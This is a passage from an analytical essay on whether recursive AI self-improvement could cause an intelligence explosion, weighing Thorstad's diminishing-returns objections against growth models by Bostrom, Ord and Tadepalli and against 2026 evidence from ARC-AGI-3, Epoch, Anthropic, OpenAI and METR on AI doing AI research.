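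His most instructive example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, so a compiler can translate its own code. Suppose an old, inefficient compiler translates the code of a new one that is very good at producing fast programs. This first version of the new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler translated it. If the programmers then use it to translate its own code, they get a second version that also runs fast. A third version made the same way will be identical to the second, because the first two versions translate code in the same way, so any further improvement requires someone to write a better compiler.

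So a program can work on itself without starting an intelligence explosion. But a compiler never has new ideas about how to write compilers, and an AI that can do research might. The compiler example doesn't show whether an AI would keep having such ideas.

Chiang's remaining doubt is about generality, or how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation, including ones it has never met. He says that an explosion implies there is essentially no limit, but the hypothesis doesn't require that. As cowtrix says, the limit might be a few orders of magnitude above us, which would leave ample room for an explosion.

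### What recent models show

Chollet later designed ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. The third came out in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it consists of 135 simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, found that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent.

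The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a person needed by the number the machine needed, and square the result. The person is the second-best of ten people who had never played the game before. A machine that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 gets 1 per cent for that level.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this scandalously good, since its predecessor had scored 0.43 per cent, and scandalously bad, since the games aren't hard for people. It was a striking case of strange intelligence, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached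 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Extra actions lower the score, so a model that solved every level but needed 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would get about the same result.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored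 with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

This gives some support to Chollet's older view that intelligence depends on its surroundings, since the same model did far better with a better memory. He has to decide which surroundings are fair, and in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* he accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not anything made specially for the test. The distinction matters because an older model scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness built by hand, and zero on an unfamiliar one. But the surroundings that made the difference for Astra were software, and if changing software is enough, dependence on surroundings won't hold machines back for long.

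It is less clear how general the improvement is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, designed by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less. When a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the model before it. Ning thinks we would see this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on games of the same type. His results can't show what training data Anthropic used, and they concern Opus 5, not Astra. A company can also choose which results to publish. EconoTimes (2026) reports Astra's two scores but notes that OpenAI gave none for GDPval, its own test of economically useful work.

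Still, the games were supposed to require the flexible thinking that machines lacked, and the best score rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in six months. That is a reason for caution about inferring a limit on what machines can do from a particular weakness they have today. The improvement doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, because they claim only that machines will always have *some* weakness, and a new one may appear each time an old one disappears.

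Other evidence favours something closer to a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Its method assumes, roughly, that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the scores. Such an index would be useless if models' results in mathematics were unrelated to their results in programming, but in practice newer and larger models tend to be better at most things.

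In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Stinson argues that getting better at programming won't improve social and practical skills. She says that in people, openness, conscientiousness and introversion best predict programming ability, and that IT is among the school subjects least closely related to general intelligence. On the index, abilities appear to have been more closely correlated in language models than her evidence would lead us to expect, but that may be because companies train their models on everything at once. A single number also describes cars fairly well, since expensive ones tend to be faster, quieter and safer, but no one part of the engine makes them so. If an AI improved itself only at programming, the correlation might no longer hold, and Stinson's objection would apply.

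### Measuring beyond the human level

A test that uses people as its standard can show that a machine matches them, but it usually can't show how far ahead the machine is. On ARC-AGI-3, a machine that needs fewer actions than the human baseline gets no extra credit for that level, so a machine slightly better than people and one vastly better would both score 100 per cent. The raw data are a little more informative. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. But a simple game takes some minimum number of moves to solve, and a player who finds the shortest solution can't show any further ability.

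We also choose tests from the things people do, so a machine with a useful ability that no person has would get no credit for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that a dolphin could fault us for performing poorly in the sea, and that we can't sense electric fields in water.

Contests between machines avoid the first problem, because a rating has no maximum. We know from such ratings that chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human player. Unsolved problems can also be used as tests. If a machine proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, people or proof-checking software can confirm the result. Such a proof shows that there was room above what people had achieved in at least one field, but not how much. Politics and war have nothing like a proof-checker, and we might have to follow a machine's advice for years to find out whether it was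 better than our own judgment.

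## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

A machine could have plenty of room to improve and still take centuries to improve that much. An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner or make it larger. Thorstad thinks this is improbable, mainly because research tends to get harder as it goes on.

### Fishing in a pond that nobody restocks

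Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish swim near the surface and bite easily. The ones that are left are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. His evidence concerns research productivity, which is how much progress a fixed amount of effort buys:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs on the American market. In the 2000s it led to less than one.
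- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.
- Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold, which means that it halved about every ten years.

The drug figures partly reflect stricter safety rules, so chips are the better comparison. But the chip figures support both sides. Moore's Law held throughout those 43 years because companies added researchers and money fast enough to make up for the falling productivity. Progress therefore doesn't have to slow as research gets harder, as long as the effort grows as fast as the difficulty. Chip companies had to pay for every extra researcher, whereas in recursive self-improvement, progress would supply the extra effort because better AI could do more of the research.

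Thorstad agrees that machines would be better than human researchers at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, which is one of the things that slow humans down. But he says good ideas would still become scarcer, because better researchers don't replenish the supply. In his 2017 response to Walsh, Yampolskiy had suggested that a system might also get better at finding improvements, and he thought it just as possible that returns wouldn't diminish. The record in drugs, crops and chips suggests that diminishing returns are more likely. Defenders have a stronger case if they accept diminishing returns and argue that the growth in effort will outweigh them, and some already include diminishing returns in their models.

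### Other reasons for doubt

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If you eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but couldn't shorten the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. AI research also depends on slow work such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and it isn't plausible that all of this will become thousands of times faster overnight.

Some limits are physical. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same area makes a chip harder to power without overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but they apply less to software. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be in sight of the best possible performance, since people have worked on them for so long, but this now looks doubtful. *The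 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in the following seven years, or about two and a half times a year.

His next argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil. Chess ratings make exponential progress look linear, as we saw, so the chess example is weaker than it seems. He invites defenders to name a measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined by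 how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every four to seven months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). But companies were also using exponentially more computing power in those years, so the trend doesn't show how much AI could improve itself with a fixed amount.

Finally, Thorstad considers the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it starts out with a low probability. He thinks we would need many excellent reasons to believe it, rather than a few suggestive ones, and asks whether Chalmers and Bostrom meet that standard.

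Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held in the 1940s and still doubt that it will hold through dozens of rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show the link between intelligence and design ability that Chalmers needs.

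### Where Bostrom's eighteen months come from

Bostrom suggests several ways recalcitrance, the effort needed for the next improvement, might stay low. Engineers could simplify a copied human brain so that it runs faster, give a machine the whole Library of Congress to read, or buy it more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible ways to make progress, but sees no reason to think the progress would last. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Companies have since trained language models on text on that scale, which made the models far more capable but did not start an intelligence explosion.

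Bostrom also suggests that a single clever idea, or passing a threshold of general reasoning, might allow a machine to improve itself quickly. Thorstad argues that these suggestions merely restate the hope they are supposed to support.

Bostrom's model of an explosion within 18 months depends on a stronger assumption. We can reproduce its figures by assuming that people working without the machine's help would double its intelligence every 18 months, that their effort stays constant, and that the machine initially contributes as much as they do. The machine's contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Each gain in intelligence therefore adds effort and makes all the effort more effective.

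If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, the first doubling would take 10.5 months rather than 7.5, and a thousandfold gain would take 13.5 years rather than just under 18 months. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, the first doubling would take 15.4 months and a thousandfold gain would take more than two thousand years.

Bostrom bases his assumption on history. He asks us to suppose that the capacity of AI systems has doubled every 18 months or so under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling. Thorstad replies that the doublings were mostly in hardware, which isn't the same as intelligence, and that effort had to rise eighteen-fold to keep chips improving. Once we correct for both, he argues, recalcitrance has been rising. He is right about chips, and this removes Bostrom's support for the assumption. But the figures don't show how recalcitrance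 behaves in AI software, which is what a self-improving program would mostly work on.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Bostrom's model is a form of hyperbolic growth, and people have tried fitting hyperbolas to real data before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* explains that the curve assumes the number of people added each year rises roughly as the square of the population, so a population twice as large adds about four times as many people a year.

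The date was von Foerster's birthday, and UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for University of Illinois alumni, describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek. But the birthday doesn't explain why the forecast failed, since the fit put the end within five and a half years of that date anyway.

The curve also kept working for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. According to the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, it fell behind around the turn of the century. The gap then widened fast. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion. The post also points out that a similar curve that reaches infinity in about 2100 fits the old data reasonably well, so the data never determined the date very precisely.

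Thorstad concludes that extending a curve can't establish that growth will last. Von Foerster's curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of history, but it failed within about forty years. Alexander (2019) explains the failure in *1960*. In von Foerster's model, more people produce more technology, which allows more people to live. This loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth slowed although technology was still improving. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop, because a society that can turn money into artificial researchers doesn't need more children to get more ideas.

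If he is right, the failed forecast is less reassuring than it looks, because the reason it failed might not apply to AI. His argument also weakens the claim that accelerating growth is extraordinary. But population growth was extremely slow for most of that history, and even at its fastest the population took more than thirty years to double. No one has observed hyperbolic growth that began with a doubling time of months.

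### A formula for the disagreement

Economists have a standard model of research that includes both the growing effort and the growing difficulty. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains how to apply it to AI in a paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2026, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. The speed at which *A* improves is then

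d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *δ* is a constant for how productive researchers are. The number *λ*, which is at most 1, measures the return to more researchers working in parallel. They duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, so if *λ* is 0.75, twice as many of them make progress only 1.68 times as fast. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then each time the technology doubles, the same researchers produce a percentage growth rate 29 per cent lower than before. This is Thorstad's pond as an equation.

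With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can, and let *A* measure how efficiently it uses computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, *C*, doubling *A* lets you run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

where *k* combines the constants. Growth is exponential if *r* is exactly 1. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, and below 1 it is slower than exponential. So the question of whether self-improvement speeds up comes down to whether *λ* is greater than *β*, or whether the extra researchers are worth more than the ideas they use up. A forecaster who longs for immortality may be tempted to choose a low *β*, but other people can check the choice.

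The table starts with *A* at 1 and sets *k* to 1 per year. If *λ* is 0.75, the rows correspond to *β* values of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

| *r* | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.76 years | 18.5 years | 122 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.25 | 0.64 years | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |

In the last row, *A* becomes infinite after four years, but its first doubling finishes only about six weeks before the one in the top row. When the fastest system has doubled, the other two have reached 1.89 and 1.81, a difference of at most 10 per cent. Measurements of AI progress aren't nearly good enough to detect that reliably. By the time the difference is obvious, the fastest system may already be most of the way to a thousandfold gain.

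Ord points out an important limitation of the model, which is that its machines never get cleverer, because *A* measures efficiency. Their number just keeps growing, so he calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks the model may still be a useful lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Why the length of each round matters

In this model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If *A* grows at the rate *A* × log *A* instead, it grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Such growth is rare in equations of this kind, but it becomes normal once we account for the fact that self-improvement happens in steps.

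An AI company designs, trains and tests a model before using it to build the next one. The time one round takes is the generation time. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and in each round gains the square of its current level. Its levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes a year, the system grows very fast, but its level is finite after any number of years because it has completed a finite number of rounds. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, so under the same rule the level would become infinite at the end of the first year, when the system that improves in rounds has only reached 2.

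So a singularity requires the rounds themselves to get shorter, fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, they are all over within a year, and even a system that gained only one unit per round would reach infinity. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains are. Yampolskiy used this same series to show that shrinking gains can still add up. Here it counts against an explosion, because the terms are waiting times instead of gains.

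The generation time can't go to zero. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a new way of making chips, months to develop a better way of training a model, and seconds to redesign the software around the model. The faster loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction between software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI would probably automate it first. If that loop were too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, software and chip technology together might still cause one, but more slowly.

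Ord finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over the work, the rounds of improvement would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. When the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher speed, and it would eventually level off as the systems approached some limit.

This is a useful correction to the mathematics, but it isn't very reassuring. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and this pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, but it would be about 310 times as high after a year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would give us a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous.

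Some measures can also go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, though its score has only risen to 100 per cent. He thinks METR's measure of task length has a similar weakness, because it could become infinite for a system that still lacked creativity or couldn't learn on the job.

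In a July interview summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe *λ* and *β* separately, so researchers usually estimate their ratio by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of the research that produced it. If both double over the same period, the ratio is 1. If efficiency doubles twice while research doubles once, it is 2. Confusingly, this ratio is often also called *r*, although *λ*/*β* is a different quantity from 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*.

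Ege Erdil and colleagues published estimates of this kind in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise their result as possibly above the threshold, with imperfect evidence that varies by field. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident, concluding in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computers.

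Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, estimates the ratio for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is barely above the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side of it. With *λ* at 0.75 and *k* at 1 per year, as in the earlier example, a thousandfold gain would take about two years at the top of the interval, six years at the central estimate and six hundred years at the bottom. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the real values of *λ* and *k* are also uncertain.

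Tadepalli also thinks that the usual model leaves something out. If research labour is a single quantity, then enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In practice, some work may be beyond them however many there are. So he separates efficiency, which is how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough:

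- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly and then waits for people to do the rest.
- If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computers across all of them.

Tadepalli's formula gives an estimate of how much the remaining human work would limit research. Suppose computing power were unlimited, so that AI did its tasks instantly and all the human researchers moved to the remaining ones. Under his preferred assumption about how far one task can make up for another, automating half the tasks would multiply total research output by at most about six, and automating nine-tenths would multiply it by at most about 370. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, automating nine-tenths would give only a tenfold gain, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of a program. So Thorstad's bottleneck is real, but it could limit research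 much less than his example suggests.

To estimate the growth of capability, Tadepalli combines METR's trend in task length with data on how long research tasks take people. He gets a ratio of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When he draws all his inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion follows in 49 per cent of cases, which leaves the question open. Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80 per cent of cases, so it looks like the likelier bottleneck.

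He finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing better figures.

### Can more thinking make up for too few computers?

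Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the artificial researchers. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of computers stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight depend on each other, software progress could accelerate only until computing power ran short. Epoch also admits that it knows of no good estimate of how strong this dependence is.

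Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers. With *σ* at 2, its effective research rises about thirtyfold. With *σ* at 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

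Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If computing power can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. They did, and the estimate of *σ* is 2.58. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use about 28 per cent more computing power per employee.

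But the AI models were also getting larger, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its best ones. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and *σ* came out at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

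The same data therefore suggest either that computing power is no obstacle or that it is a decisive one. An explosion is at least possible if *σ* is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

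Defenders also object that a low *σ* gives absurd predictions for large changes in computing power. If today's AI companies had all their staff but only an abacus to compute with, a formula based on that starting point, with *σ* set at 0.5, would predict that unlimited modern computers could only double the speed of their research. A formula that works for small changes around today's mix of people and computers may therefore fail for very large ones. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that the true limit is high. It also applies to optimists who rely on the estimate of 2.58, because an explosion would go far outside the range of their data. Whitfill has since suggested in an online discussion that *σ* might fall over time, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out once *σ* dropped below 1.

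Forethought accepts that limited experiments and long training runs would slow self-improvement, but argues that there are plausible ways around both. For example, an AI might make training faster, so that each generation arrived sooner than the last. Ord agrees that this would shorten the time between generations for a while, but expects training to reach some minimum length.

### Is progress already feeding on itself?

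Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking only whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating now. They add up the ways better algorithms affect the search for further ones. Past discoveries may make the next ones harder or easier to find. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent in total, progress accelerates even with no more people or computers.

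Using Epoch's index of AI capabilities, they calculate that this happens if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since companies introduced coding agents. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

This doesn't contradict Tadepalli's 49 per cent, because his model describes where the process leads in the long run. Ord also warns, in a point that applies to both results, that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. It would also help to know how the strength of the loop is changing. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing lately, and in their model it could pass the threshold while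 people were still doing part of the research.

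## What AI's part in AI research shows so far

Most of the evidence on whether this loop is getting stronger comes from the companies that run it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the fullest accounts, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. In September it added an index of how much of its research Claude does.

### What Anthropic counts

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who or what scored it |
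|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Software that attributes lines to their author |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Timing, with fixed correctness checks |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude |
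| Next research step better than the human's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A separate Claude |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | A separate Claude |

The first row shows how many lines of code were merged, meaning accepted into the company's codebase, regardless of their value. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

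The training task is better evidence, because nobody has to judge the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same program and asks it to make it run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is a small version of a research project. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But people set the goal in advance, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up on this task as a speed-up in real training.

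To test the judgement of its Claude models, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 64 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher, because the test used only moments when the human choice could be improved. On another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

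In its most ambitious test, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They also designed all the experiments, so unlike Chiang's compiler, they had new ideas about the task. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

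The September index covers much more of the company's work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" a task (AL4) when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. AI at least collaborated (AL3 or above) on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

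Using Claude as the judge could distort these results in two ways. If it overscored all work by the same amount, every score would be too high, but this wouldn't create a rising trend. If it gave higher scores to work like its own, and newer models resembled it more closely, that might create one. Nothing published shows that this happened, and the 20 per cent result suggests that Claude doesn't simply score mach

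 work higher. Outside researchers could check by grading a sample of the same work themselves.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

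This intern needs a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI, too, used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded, and it left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July.

Other OpenAI figures measure activity. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But this total also includes time agents spend running without making progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

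In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the company's first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold is part of OpenAI's own safety rules and concerns what a model can do, so it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

### Why a share of the work is not a rate of progress

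Suppose the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time. If Claude did all of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

The same applies to code. If an engineer spends a fifth of the day writing code, a machine that writes all of it makes the engineer at most 1.25 times as productive. Thorstad and Anthropic both raise this problem, which Anthropic calls Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

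An intelligence explosion also requires the rate of progress to keep rising, so a higher rate alone isn't enough. To tell whether the rate is still rising, we have to look at how fast the models themselves improve.

### What the public record shows

The length of tasks that AI models can do, which METR calls the time horizon, has grown quickly. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

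However, this measure is near its upper limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to establish how long a skilled person would need for each one. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in the second half of 2026, when AI was doing far more of the research.

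Epoch's index has no such ceiling. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch thinks a new, faster trend began in early 2024. The index has risen roughly steadily since then. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year.

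During this period, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent, but the best public models kept improving at much the same rate. This is a problem for the view that an explosion is under way. One explanation for the steady rate is that AI doesn't help much. Another is that research has been getting harder, as Thorstad says, and AI's help kept the rate from falling. We can't choose between these explanations without knowing what happens inside the companies.

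### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, with Anthropic's permission, a small METR team examined the company's benchmark results for released and unreleased models, its training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR published its findings on 5 November.

On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Subtracting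 AI's contribution would leave Anthropic progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop is accelerating progress, but it is still fragile. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Compute could have kept growing at its old rate, so the result doesn't show what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of computers, which is the condition in most models of a software explosion.

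The staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This is compatible with overall progress only 1.9 times as fast. If half of the work becomes 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also be wrong. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

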